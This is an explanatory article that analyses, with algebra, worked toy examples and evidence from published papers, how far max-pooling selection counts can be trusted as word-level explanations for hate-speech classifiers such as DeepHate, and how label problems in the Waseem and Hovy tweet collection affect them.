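# Explaining an abuse classifier by counting how often each word is selected, and how far the explanation can be trusted

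## How selection counts are computed and where they come from

An abuse classifier is a model that labels a text as hateful, offensive, toxic or harmless. Researchers train such models on messages that people have already labelled. Social media platforms are the obvious users because they are under pressure to find abuse quickly. The classifier outputs a label, usually with a probability, but this does not show a moderator or the person who wrote the message which words led to the label. Highlights are meant to identify those words. Software colours each word in proportion to a score, and the reader takes the most strongly coloured words as the reason for the label.

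One such score counts how often each word is selected. Some classifiers build their numerical summary of a message by max pooling, which keeps the largest value that any word supplies for each position in the summary. A word's score is the fraction of positions whose value it supplies, so it lies between 0 and 1 and can set the depth of the word's colour. The score takes almost no computation and comes directly from the model's own calculations, but it is harder to establish whether it shows why the model assigned the label.

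### From words to a label

A classifier of this kind first splits the text into tokens, the units it processes one by one. A token can be a word or part of a word, but in the hate speech models described below, each token is a whole word or a punctuation mark. The classifier then represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, learned in earlier training on a large body of text.

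The next component is usually an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads the tokens in order and updates a running state. Yoav Goldberg's *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) gives the general form, in which the state at each token is a function of that token and the previous state, and so depends on all the tokens up to that point. A two-directional LSTM adds a second network that runs from the last token to the first. Together, the two networks give every token a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on the text to its left and right.

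So the hidden state at the word "woman" is closer to a description of the whole message from that word's position than a description of the word alone. Any method that credits a token for its hidden state also credits it for information that came from the surrounding tokens.

Messages differ in length, but the final classification layer needs an input of fixed size, so the model uses max pooling. If each token's hidden state has d coordinates, max pooling keeps the largest value of each coordinate across all the tokens, which leaves d numbers regardless of the message's length. The classification layer turns those d numbers into a logit (a raw score) for each label, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the LSTM and the classification layer together. The LSTM therefore learns to produce large values where they help to get the label right, which is the reason to expect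 the tokens that supply the largest values to be informative.

### The selection share

Write h_tj for the value of coordinate j in the hidden state of token t. The selection count of token t is the number of coordinates in which it has the largest value, and the selection share is that count divided by d:

s_t = (1/d) × (number of coordinates j for which token t has the largest h_tj)

If the summary has 512 coordinates, a word selected for 128 of them scores 128/512 = 0.25. Scores range from 0, for a word that is never selected, to 1, for a word selected for every coordinate.

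Goldberg's primer illustrates pooling with a matrix of five rows and three columns. If the rows stand for tokens and the columns for coordinates, the selection counts are as follows.

| Token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Selection count | Selection share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
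| E | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Token D loses the first coordinate to B by 7 to 9 and gets nothing for coming close.

Each coordinate counts toward one token (when two tie, software normally credits just one), so the shares in a text sum to 1 and the average share among n tokens is 1/n. A share of 0.25 is therefore two and a half times the average in a tweet of 10 tokens and ten times the average in a tweet of 40. In a message of two tokens, it is below the average of 0.5.

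Dividing by d makes shares from encoders of different sizes comparable. For example, 128 wins out of 512 and 1,024 wins out of 4,096 both give 0.25. Shares from texts of different lengths are still not comparable, because the average share is 1/n. A colour scale with fixed steps will tend to show long messages in paler colours than short ones, and a rule such as "mark every word above 0.2" will mark fewer words in them. Multiplying each share by n would make the average 1 in every text, but the hate speech papers discussed below only divide by d.

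Each of the 512 coordinates must go to some token, so the total is the same for a harmless message as for a vicious one. Even in "see you at the station at six", some word will rank highest. A high share therefore can't by itself be a sign of abuse. At most, the shares rank the words within one message.

### Where the count comes from

Collobert, Weston and colleagues plotted selection counts in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), before hate speech researchers used them. Their task was to label a word's role in relation to a given verb, such as whether the word names the person acting or the thing acted on. They pooled with the maximum rather than the average because most words in a sentence don't affect the role of any particular word, and an average would include them all. They then plotted how many of the 300 features the pooling step took from each position in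 a sentence. The selected features clustered around the verb ("report") and the word to be labelled ("proposed" in one plot, "often" in another).

The set-up made this reassuring result likely. Collobert, Weston and colleagues gave the network each word along with its distance from the verb and from the target word, so the input marked the two places that mattered. A tweet has no comparable marker for the abusive word.

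Later work most closely resembles the version in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, by Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017). They trained an encoder, a network that turns any sentence into a list of numbers, meant to be useful for many tasks. The training data were some 570,000 pairs of English sentences, labeled by people for whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Of the seven designs they compared, a bidirectional LSTM with max pooling and 4,096 coordinates did best. In an appendix, they reported how many times the pooling step selected each hidden state for a few sentences, before and after training.

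Conneau and colleagues described the hidden state at a word as a representation of the sentence centred on that word, and warned that it also carries information from the rest of the sentence. They did not present the selection counts as reasons for a label, and the counts could hardly have served as reasons in their design, because the encoder summarises each sentence of a pair separately and a classifier compares the two summaries afterwards. A sentence such as "Two women are embracing while holding to go packages" therefore has the same selection counts whichever sentence it is paired with, even when the correct label changes.

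The wording became less precise when the count was released as a tool. Facebook's code for the encoder includes a function that passes one sentence through the LSTM, counts the winning positions, converts the counts to percentages (selection shares multiplied by 100) and draws a bar chart. The chart is titled "Visualisation of words importance". In the README for *InferSent*, as the encoder is known, the developers offer the function as a way to see "the importance that our model attributes to each word". Their next line, which does not appear on the chart, is more exact and refers to importance in the encoding of a sentence.

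The code also determines some details that the formula leaves open. Before counting, it adds a marker at the start and end of the sentence, and either marker can be selected for a coordinate, just as a word can. The README's example, "A man plays an instrument.", has six visible tokens including the full stop, but its chart has eight bars, so the average share is 12.5 per cent rather than 16.7. The markers can matter a good deal, since Conneau and colleagues found that an untrained encoder favours the first and last hidden states. The code also drops words that have no embedding before the LSTM runs, so they get no bar, even if a human reader would think them important. A fixed vocabulary can lack the slang and deliberate misspellings found in abusive messages.

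Padding causes a subtler problem. The software processes sentences in batches and pads the shorter ones with zeros to match the longest. The first version of the encoder includes those zeros in the pooling, so if every real token has a negative value in some coordinate, a zero is selected as the largest. The summary of a sentence can then depend on which other sentences are in its batch. The developers acknowledged the inconvenience, and the second version replaces the zeros with a huge negative number that is never selected. The plotting function processes one sentence at a time, without padding. With the first version, the chart may therefore show selections from a slightly different summary than the one a classifier received when the same sentence was processed in a batch. Anyone who counts selections in their own model also has to decide how to handle markers and padding.

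### Adoption for hate speech

In *Transfer Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Rizoiu, Wang and colleagues (2019) brought selection counts to abuse detection. They note that in 2018 Wang had already used the strongest activations of a pooling layer to find the words behind a hate speech classification, and had reported that not all of those words were hateful.

Their classifier, DeepHate, first cleans the tweet by deleting web links, emojis and repeated punctuation, but it keeps common words such as "the" and "but". These common words can therefore receive a share, while an emoji never can, even if it carried the insult. The cleaned text goes to ELMo, a general-purpose network trained on a large body of text, which gives each word an embedding already adjusted to the sentence around it. A two-layer bidirectional LSTM with a hidden size of 512 then adapts these embeddings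 to hate speech. Max pooling and a classification layer follow. Both ELMo and the LSTM therefore add context to each word's representation before anything is counted.

Rizoiu and colleagues also tried an attention mechanism, in which the model learns a weight for each token, but kept max pooling because it predicted better. They trained and tested on two collections of English tweets. One has 15,216 labeled racist, sexist or harmless, and the other has 22,304 labeled hateful, offensive or harmless.

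The score is the selection share defined above, with d = 512. Rizoiu and colleagues describe taking the maximum for each coordinate over the values from both the forward and backward passes. On that description, each word has two values per coordinate, and its count includes every coordinate where either value is the maximum, so the shares still sum to 1. The encoder of Conneau and colleagues instead concatenates the two passes, so each maximum is taken over values from only one direction.

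They illustrated the score with six highlighted tweets and wrote that the higher a word's score, the more representative it is for the summary of the sentence "and for the hate prediction".

Their claim about the summary is true by construction, at least if "representative" means supplying many of the summary's numbers. They gave no argument for their claim about the prediction, which needs one. The count is complete before the classification layer runs, and that layer may give one coordinate a large weight and another almost none. Their second model, t-DeepHate, illustrates the problem. In this transfer learning version, both collections of tweets pass through the same LSTM and pooling step, then go to separate classification layers. One layer chooses between racist, sexist and harmless, the other between hateful, offensive and harmless. Each tweet has a single summary and a single set of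 selection shares, so its highlight would be the same whichever layer classified it and whatever label came out. The selection shares therefore can't be specific to the label they are supposed to explain.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues published the work in a journal four years later as *Transfer learning for hate speech detection in social media* (2023). The models were renamed HateNet and t-HateNet, and the training procedure changed, with 10 passes through the data instead of 1,000. The paper scores words as before, dividing the same count by 512, and again highlights six tweets. It also repeats the sentence about the summary and the hate prediction nearly word for word.

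Yuan and colleagues now write, though, that counting selections can highlight the words that "contribute most to the classifier decision", which is a stronger claim than "representative". They also call the count a proxy for isolating hateful content, and cite Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*, which disputed the use of attention weights as explanations. Despite that criticism, they find that the method "succeeds in highlighting hateful content". They support this with the highlighted tweets, but report no test of how changing the words affects the output. The journal version also gives the size of the last fully connected layer as 128. Since there are only three labels, this suggests a further layer between the summary and the logits, which the count also leaves out.

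### What the model used and what people find convincing

"Succeeds" here could mean that the coloured words are the ones that drove the classifier's output, or that a reader would recognise them as hateful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard names for these two properties. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They cite a slightly earlier version of the distinction by Herman (2017), who separated descriptive explanations from persuasive ones in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* and worried that tuning explanations to people's preferences would build in their biases.

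An explanation can have either property without the other. If a classifier has learned from its training data that tweets with a certain harmless word tend to be labelled "sexist", a faithful highlight will colour that word, and it will look like a mistake to a reader. A highlight that always coloured the rudest word in the message would nearly always look right, even if the model rarely relied on that word. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation may be convincing whether or not the model's answer was correct.

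An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would contain no information about how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A moderator deciding whether to remove a tweet could make the same mistake about its highlighted words.

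Two of their recommendations apply to selection counts. The first is that faithfulness should not be measured by how good an explanation looks to people, because people can't see what the model did; if they could, they would not need the explanation. By that standard, highlighted words that look hateful are evidence only of plausibility. The second is that an explanation should not be trusted just because it is a by-product of the model's own workings. People once trusted attention weights for that reason, and later studies cast doubt on them. It is easy to trust selection counts for the same reason, perhaps even more, since they are an exact record of one step in the computation. How much that step reveals about the steps after it needs to be tested.

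*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. For highlights, the usual one is the erasure test, which removes or masks the highlighted words and measures how much the output changes. Its known weakness is that a sentence with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs and would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which texts. For selection counts, that means asking how often the words with the largest shares are also the words whose removal changes the label.

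## What the mathematics shows about counts and contributions

We mostly need experiments to find out whether the words selected most often also decide the label, but part of the answer follows from algebra. If the classifier's final layer is linear, the logit for a class divides exactly into one contribution per token, and each token's contribution can be compared with its selection share.

### Splitting a logit among the words

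Write m_j for the value of coordinate j in the summary and W_cj for the weight that the final layer gives that coordinate for class c. The bias b_c is a constant that the layer adds for class c whatever the message. A linear layer then computes

z_c = b_c + W_c1 × m_1 + W_c2 × m_2 + … + W_cd × m_d

Max pooling makes each m_j a copy of one token's value, so each term in the sum belongs to the token that won the coordinate. Grouping the terms by token gives

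z_c = b_c + (sum over tokens t) (sum over coordinates j won by t) W_cj × h_tj

The inner sum is the contribution of token t to class c. The contributions and the bias add up exactly to the logit. Replacing every product W_cj × h_tj with 1 turns the inner sum into the selection count.

Both steps have precedents. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that practitioners regularly debug linear models by looking at each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a classifier's output score backwards through the network. At the max-pooling layer, the paper's "winner-take-all" rule gives the whole amount to the position that supplied the maximum.

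### A worked example

This example uses the message "you are a clown" and a toy classifier with six coordinates and a single logit, for "abusive". The numbers are made up.

| | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 | Coord. 5 | Coord. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| you | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| are | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| clown | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
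| Summary | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Winner | you | are | are | you | clown | you |
| Weight for "abusive" | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | −1 |

"You" is selected for three coordinates and contributes 0.15 + 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.05. "Clown" is selected for only one, but contributes 3 × 0.9 = 2.70. With a bias of −1, the logit is 1.45, or a probability of 0.81 that the message is abusive. The last column below gives the logit after deleting one token's row from the table and pooling again, with the other hidden states held fixed.

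| Token | Selection share | Contribution | Logit without the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| you | 0.50 | −0.05 | 1.45 |
| are | 0.33 | −0.20 | 1.50 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| clown | 0.17 | 2.70 | −0.65 |

A highlight based on shares would colour "you" most strongly and "clown" only faintly. Yet deleting "you" does not change the logit, while deleting "clown" lowers the probability to 0.34 and changes the label.

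The example is built to make the two measures disagree. It shows that disagreement is mathematically possible, but gives no estimate of how often it occurs in a trained model.

### What the count leaves out

The count does not depend on the weight, its sign, the size of the winning value or the class. Each change below, made on its own to the toy classifier, turns the label from abusive to harmless without altering any token's share.

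| Change | Logit | Probability of "abusive" | Share of "clown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| The value of "clown" in coordinate 5 drops from 0.9 to 0.3 | −0.35 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| The weight of coordinate 5 drops from 3 to 0 | −1.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| All weights and the bias change sign | −1.45 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The highlight is the same in all four rows. Yet in the third row the classifier no longer uses the only coordinate for which "clown" was selected, and in the fourth everything that counted toward abuse now counts against it.

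A single word's selections can also differ in sign. "You" is selected at coordinate 6, which has a weight of −1, so that selection is evidence that the message is harmless. The count adds it to the word's other two selections as if all three were evidence for the same class.

When there are several labels, each has its own row of weights and so its own set of contributions. The probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so explaining why a classifier chose "sexist" over "harmless" requires subtracting a word's contribution to "harmless" from its contribution to "sexist". A word that adds 2 to both logits does not affect the choice between them, however many coordinates it is selected for. Correcting the count with these weights takes little extra computation because they are already in the model, and researchers have used a weighted count for medical codes.

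### When the final layer is not linear

The exact split needs a linear layer directly after the pooling. Conneau and colleagues' network for comparing sentence pairs had a hidden layer of 512 units, so the split would not hold there. It would hold when they reused the encoder for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review, because they put a plain logistic regression on top. Rizoiu and colleagues describe the last unit of DeepHate only as "a differentiable classifier". If it contains a further layer, as the later journal version seems to, the formula does not apply without changes.

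A non-linear layer can make the effect of one coordinate depend on another. Suppose a hidden unit adds two coordinates, subtracts 1 and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. One word supplies 0.6 for the first coordinate and another supplies 0.7 for the second, so the unit outputs 0.3. Setting either coordinate to 0 reduces the output to 0. By that test, each word is responsible for the whole 0.3, and the two effects add up to 0.6, twice the unit's output. An abuse classifier might well have learned such a unit to detect abuse that requires both an insult and a target.

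Any division of the 0.3 requires an additional rule. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) adopts one for a max-pooled text classifier. The rule works backwards from the output one layer at a time, dividing each unit's value among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. A small constant keeps the results from becoming extremely large when the divisor is near zero. Gradient methods instead replace each W_cj with the slope of the logit at that particular summary. This is accurate for small changes but not necessarily for the removal of a word.

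### The gap to the runner-up

Even with a linear layer, a contribution is not the same as the effect of removing the word. When a token disappears, the coordinates it had won don't fall to zero. The next-largest value takes over. Writing r_j for that runner-up, the drop in the logit when token t goes and the other hidden states stay fixed is

(sum over coordinates j won by t) W_cj × (h_tj − r_j)

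"Clown" contributes 2.70, but "a" has 0.2 in the fifth coordinate, so removing "clown" lowers the score by 3 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 2.10. For "you", the gap is 0.1 in each of its three coordinates, and the effects cancel because the weights of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 sum to zero.

However large a word's contribution, removing it can have little effect if another word has nearly as high a value in the same coordinates. Suppose the message had a second insult, with 0.88 in the fifth coordinate, that was not selected in any coordinate. Removing "clown" would then lower the logit only from 1.45 to 1.39. Removing the second insult alone would change nothing, but removing both would lower the logit to −0.65. The second insult's share and contribution are both 0, though a moderator would surely want it marked.

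The count is also unstable when the runner-up in a coordinate is close to the winner. If the value of "clown" in the original four-word example rises from 0.2 to 0.31 in coordinate 1 and from 0.3 to 0.41 in coordinate 6, "clown" wins both coordinates from "you". Its share rises from 0.17 to 0.50 and the share of "you" falls from 0.50 to 0.17, while the logit changes only from 1.45 to 1.445. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats such jumps as a defect in an explanation. It tests explanation methods on a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and shows that some standard methods switch abruptly from one input to the other although the output changes smoothly, while at least one makes a gradual transition.

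The amount of credit to give the runner-up is partly a matter of choice. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) includes a fast way to compute Shapley values for a maximum. A Shapley value is a word's average effect over every order in which the words could be added. With 0 as the starting value, the 2.70 from coordinate 5 would divide into 2.35 for "clown", 0.25 for "a" and 0.10 for "you". So "clown" can reasonably get 2.70, 2.35 or 2.10, depending on the question. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, the smaller of 1 and 3. Their own method gives all the credit to the 1, while a Shapley calculation gives half to each, and they call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Ranked by share, "clown" is near the bottom of the words that won anything, but none of its three possible figures would put it near there.

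In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) built a network that classifies a three-dimensional object from a set of points on its surface. The network computes features for each point separately, then max pools them. They proved that the output depends only on the "critical" points, which supply the maximum for at least one coordinate of the pooled vector. There are at most as many critical points as coordinates. Deleting any other points, including runners-up, does not change the output. This holds for any continuous function after the pooling step, linear or not.

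*Learning to Sample* (2018) reports that removing every critical point lowered PointNet's accuracy only from 89.2 to 87.7 per cent on a collection of objects in 40 categories. In a simpler version of the network, critical points made up 429 of the 1,024 points on average. The paper attributes the small drop in accuracy to redundancy. The summary uses 1,024 numbers to identify one of 40 categories, and the layers after it are non-linear, so quite different summaries can lead to the same answer.

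Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They removed just 200 of 1,024 points, choosing those with the largest selection counts, and accuracy on the same collection of objects fell to 58.1 per cent. The likely reason for the difference is that they removed the points in stages and counted again after each stage. Runners-up that moved into first place then became candidates for removal themselves. Their comparison of three ways to choose the 200 points is also the most direct test of the count as a ranking:

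| How the 200 points were chosen | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Accuracy on 40 object categories |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 94.8% | 87.7% |
| By selection count | 80.0% | 58.1% |
| By a gradient-based score | 49.2% | 44.3% |

So the count is informative about what this network uses, but the gradient-based score, which accounts for the later layers, is more informative, especially on the digits.

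Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, distinguish a point's actual contribution from its potential to contribute if other points were missing. They rank points by the total size of their features before pooling. PointNet's accuracy, averaged over removals of 10 to 90 per cent of the points, fell to 39.2 when they removed the highest-ranked points first, compared with 64.1 when they removed the critical points first and 68.7 when they removed points at random. However, they gave every critical point the same score, so the comparison tests whether a point was selected at all, not how many times. *InfoCons* (2025) still lists critical points among the attribution methods for such networks.

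### One classifier written in two ways

The selection count also depends on how the model happens to be written down, and this problem is unrelated to runners-up.

Suppose we replace the fifth coordinate of the toy classifier with six identical copies, each with a weight of 0.5 instead of the original 3. "Clown" has a value of 0.9 in every copy, so together the copies add 6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.70, as before. The copies always have equal values, so the classifier's output is unchanged for every message. But "clown" is now selected in six of the eleven coordinates, so its share rises from 1/6 to 6/11 and it moves from third to first in the ranking.

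Replacing coordinate 6 with six copies, each with a weight of −1/6, pushes the ranking the other way, raising the share of "you" to 8/11 and lowering that of "clown" to 1/11. A word's share can also rise from zero. Suppose the original classifier gains a seventh coordinate, equal to the first with its sign reversed, with a weight of 0. "A" has the largest value there (0, against −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3), so its share rises to 1/7, even though the new coordinate has no effect on the classifier's output.

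Engineers use the copying step to widen a trained network without losing what it has learned. *Net2Net* (2015) introduced the method, which duplicates a unit along with its incoming weights, then divides the outgoing weight by the number of copies. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) restates the rule and gives the general formula. In practice, engineers also add a little noise so that the copies can diverge in later training.

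Sundararajan and colleagues made this principle a formal requirement called implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every input, an attribution method should give them the same attributions. They argue that attribution means assigning credit or blame for the output, a definition that doesn't refer to how the network is built. They also point out that, in practice, a network with more freedom than it needs can represent the same function with different sets of parameters, and the random starting point of training may determine which set it reaches. An attribution method without this property could therefore highlight different words for two abuse classifiers that give the same output for every tweet.

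Their requirement is strict, and established methods fail it. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small equivalent networks for which layer-wise relevance propagation returns different attributions. The contribution formula fails as well. It still gives "clown" 2.70 after the copying, but adding 0.5 to every token's value in coordinate 4 and subtracting 0.25 from the bias raises the contribution of "you" from −0.05 to 0.20 without changing the outputs. The gap to the runner-up doesn't change, so the removal effect passes this test too. The only measures sure to pass in every case are those that depend only on the model's outputs, such as the change in probability when the model runs again on the message without the word.

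One could defend the count as a description of the implementation. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) allows that attribution methods may depend on how a model is implemented, although its own framework excludes such methods. This defence is reasonable for engineers who want to see what the pooling step is doing, but weak for a highlight presented as showing why a tweet got its label, because an implementation change that affects no label can reorder the words.

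Training also does not make the coordinates equal units of evidence. Rizoiu and colleagues chose the hidden size that predicted best on held-out data. Conneau and colleagues found that wider encoders did better when reused for new tasks, while results on the original task stayed fairly stable. They suggested that the extra width held information not directly relevant to the original task. Such a coordinate adds as much to a word's selection count as the most heavily weighted coordinate does.

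### Context inside a hidden state

The calculations so far attribute each hidden state entirely to the word at its position, but in an LSTM, a hidden state also carries information from the surrounding words.

*Why and when should you pool?* (Maini, Kolluru and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for how each coordinate of the summary in a two-directional LSTM with max pooling responds to a small change in the hidden state at word t. If t is selected for that coordinate, the rate of change is 1. If another word k is selected, it is the rate at which the hidden state at k responds to the one at t, which can be nonzero. A word can therefore be selected for no coordinate and still affect all of them through the hidden states of the selected words.

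Suppose 0.4 of the 0.9 at "clown" is there only because the message began with "you", and the value would be 0.5 in "I saw a clown". If the model reads the message again without "you", and nothing else changes, the logit falls from 1.45 to 0.25 and the probability from 0.81 to 0.56. The earlier table showed a removal effect of zero for "you" because the calculation held the other states fixed. The contribution formula also leaves out this effect, since it assigns the entire 2.70 to "clown".

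This also makes a selection at an apparently empty word hard to interpret. In a tweet that opens "I'm not sexist but", the hidden state at "but" can hold much of the information from the opening phrase and from what follows. A high share for "but" might mean that the model relies on the phrase, that it relies on the word itself, or that the word was selected for many coordinates with little weight, and the count is the same in each case.

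Context can't explain every such selection, though. In *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, Madasu and Rao (2019) counted selections in a sentiment model that processed each word separately. In "it is also stupider", nearly half of the selections still went to "is", which looks more like an accident.

Separating a word's contribution from that of its context requires a further calculation inside the hidden state. For a character-level convolutional network, *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction* (2018) finds the position with the maximum value, then divides that value into a part due to a chosen set of characters and a part due to everything else. For recurrent networks that classify from the last hidden state, *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) splits the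 logit into one term per word, accounting for how evidence from earlier words fades as the network processes later ones. The selection count identifies the position of the maximum but does not divide its value in either way.

### When the count would track contributions

A selection count measures exactly how much of the summary comes from the hidden state at each position. If a position's count is zero, then by the theorem of Qi and colleagues, discarding its hidden state before pooling would not change the classifier's output.

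This guarantee has little practical value for tweets. Levi and Gilboa point out that when a network like PointNet receives more points than it has coordinates, at least the excess points must have no influence. A tweet has only a few dozen tokens and DeepHate has 512 coordinates, so every token can have a nonzero count. With an LSTM, discarding a word's hidden state also leaves traces of the word in the neighbouring states.

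To see when the count would also rank words by contribution, write the contribution as a product:

contribution of t = (selection count of t) × (average of W_cj × h_tj over the coordinates t won)

If that average were the same positive number for every word, counts and contributions would be exactly proportional. This requires similar weights, similar winning values and, above all, weights of the same sign. In the toy classifier the averages are about −0.02 for "you", −0.10 for "are" and 2.70 for "clown", so the counts are not proportional to the contributions.

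With hundreds of coordinates, the differences might average out. Suppose the products have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the size of a coordinate's product is unrelated to which word wins it. If one word wins 40 coordinates and another wins 20, their contributions differ by 20μ on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.7σ (σ times the square root of 60). The word with the larger count will have the larger contribution about 98 per cent of the time if μ is roughly three quarters of σ, which allows for some negative products but not many. If positive and negative products are about equally common and equally large, μ is close to zero, and the word with the larger count is about as likely to have the smaller contribution as the larger one.

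Training could make the count more or less accurate. Rizoiu and colleagues used weight decay, which penalises large weights. In the final layer, a squared penalty is 9 for one weight of 3 but only 1.5 for six weights of 0.5. This somewhat favours spreading evidence over many coordinates, which would make the count more accurate. However, the penalty also applies to the incoming weights that the extra coordinates need, so the net effect isn't obvious. Training also favours giving the heaviest weights to coordinates that respond to informative words. Those words would then have larger products than the rest, and the count would understate their contributions.

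The experiments on shapes suggest that the count works better as a coarse filter than as a way to pick out the few most important inputs. *Learning to Sample* also kept only the points with the largest counts. With 256 of the 1,024 points left, accuracy was 86.3 per cent, compared with 87.3 per cent for the full set and 81.2 per cent for 256 points chosen to be far apart. With 16 left, it was 12.5 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent for the spread-out points. Highlighting two or three words in a tweet is closer to picking out the few most important inputs than to coarse filtering.

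## What published highlights of hateful tweets show

We can't work out from the algebra how often selection counts mislead on real tweets. For DeepHate, the published evidence is one figure with six highlighted tweets, which Rizoiu and colleagues printed in 2019 and Yuan and colleagues reused in 2023. The classifier labelled all six abusive, which matched the human label for three and was a false alarm for the other three.

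| Tweet, in paraphrase | Classifier's label | Human label | The researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retweet: "I'm not sexist but" women comedians aren't funny | Sexist | Sexist | "But", "woman" and "RT" score high |
| A complaint about disloyal people, with a racial and a sexist slur used as slang | Offensive | Offensive | The offensive slang scores high |
| A claim that what Muslims contribute is more often destructive | Racist | Racist | "Destructive" scores high |
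| A criticism of an awards show where someone on stage kept calling a woman a sexist slur | Sexist | Harmless | It resembles sexist language because it draws attention to sexism |
| A promise to bash something "if it's trash", and a wish that a man go back to jail | Offensive | Harmless | The style resembles that of offensive tweets |
| A question about how a caliph who represents all Muslims can run and hide | Racist | Harmless | It uses words related to Islam |

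Rizoiu and colleagues say that most tweets labelled sexist in the training data start with "I'm not a sexist, but" or a variation. They think the high scores of "but" and "woman" (the tweet has "women") reflect this pattern. They call the high score of "RT", the marker for a retweet, strange and don't explain it. They describe the high scores for offensive slang and for "destructive" as correct, which is a judgement of plausibility.

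They attribute the false alarms to word choice and style and, for the tweet about the caliph, to training data in which racism nearly always concerns Islam. They name no high-scoring word in any of these tweets. Anyone who knew the data could have given the same explanations from the text and the label, without seeing the coloured highlights.

### Where the training tweets came from

The sexist and racist examples come from a collection of 15,216 tweets. Rizoiu and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper by Zeerak Waseem alone, but its size and three labels fit an earlier collection from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016). Waseem and Hovy built that collection by searching Twitter for 17 terms, including "feminazi", "islam terrorism" and "MKR", short for the Australian television show *My Kitchen Rules*.

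The mix-up affects one of the data problems Rizoiu and colleagues raise. They suspect that many tweets labelled sexist are harmless, such as one asking how to promote gender equality without sounding like a "feminazi". In support, they quote Waseem's remark that false positives are the main cause of error. But the remark comes from the later paper, which has its own collection of 6,909 tweets, according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). Waseem relabelled 2,876 of the original tweets for that paper, so the remark may not apply to the labels DeepHate learned from.

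Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) give better evidence for the same suspicion in *Call me sexist, but*. They wrote a definition of sexism based on psychological questionnaires and had five people judge each tweet in a sample. Of 678 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled sexist, a majority of the judges found only 278 sexist. Of 678 labelled harmless, only 8 were judged sexist. Waseem and Hovy had seen signs of this problem when they asked an outside annotator to review their labels, as 85 per cent of the disagreements concerned sexism. For example, they had labelled a complaint about horrible lemon tarts on *My Kitchen Rules* as sexist, and the annotator had not.

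The classifier's label and the human label may both be wrong even when they match. If they are, the highlighted words can't show what makes the tweet sexist, although they could still show what the classifier learned from bad labels.

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, counted the tweets by author and found that an account called "Yes You're Sexist" had posted 1,320 of the sexist ones. According to HuffPost UK's *'Yes, You're Sexist' Twitter Account Kicks Misogyny In The Balls*, the account shamed people who began a sentence with "I'm not sexist but" by retweeting them. These retweets would put "RT" and "but" together in many tweets labelled sexist, which may explain the score that Rizoiu and colleagues found strange.

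The phrase "I'm not sexist, but" may also have influenced the people who labelled the tweets. In a pilot study, Samory and colleagues found that annotators who saw "call me sexist, but" tended to assume the rest of the tweet was sexist, so the researchers removed those words before collecting their final labels. If "I'm not sexist, but" has the same effect, a classifier that relies on it has learned more about how people label tweets than about sexism.

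Yuan and colleagues add that most of the sexist tweets are about a single television show, and they repeat that most start with the "not sexist" phrase. They give no count for either claim, but if both are true, some tweets must fit both descriptions.

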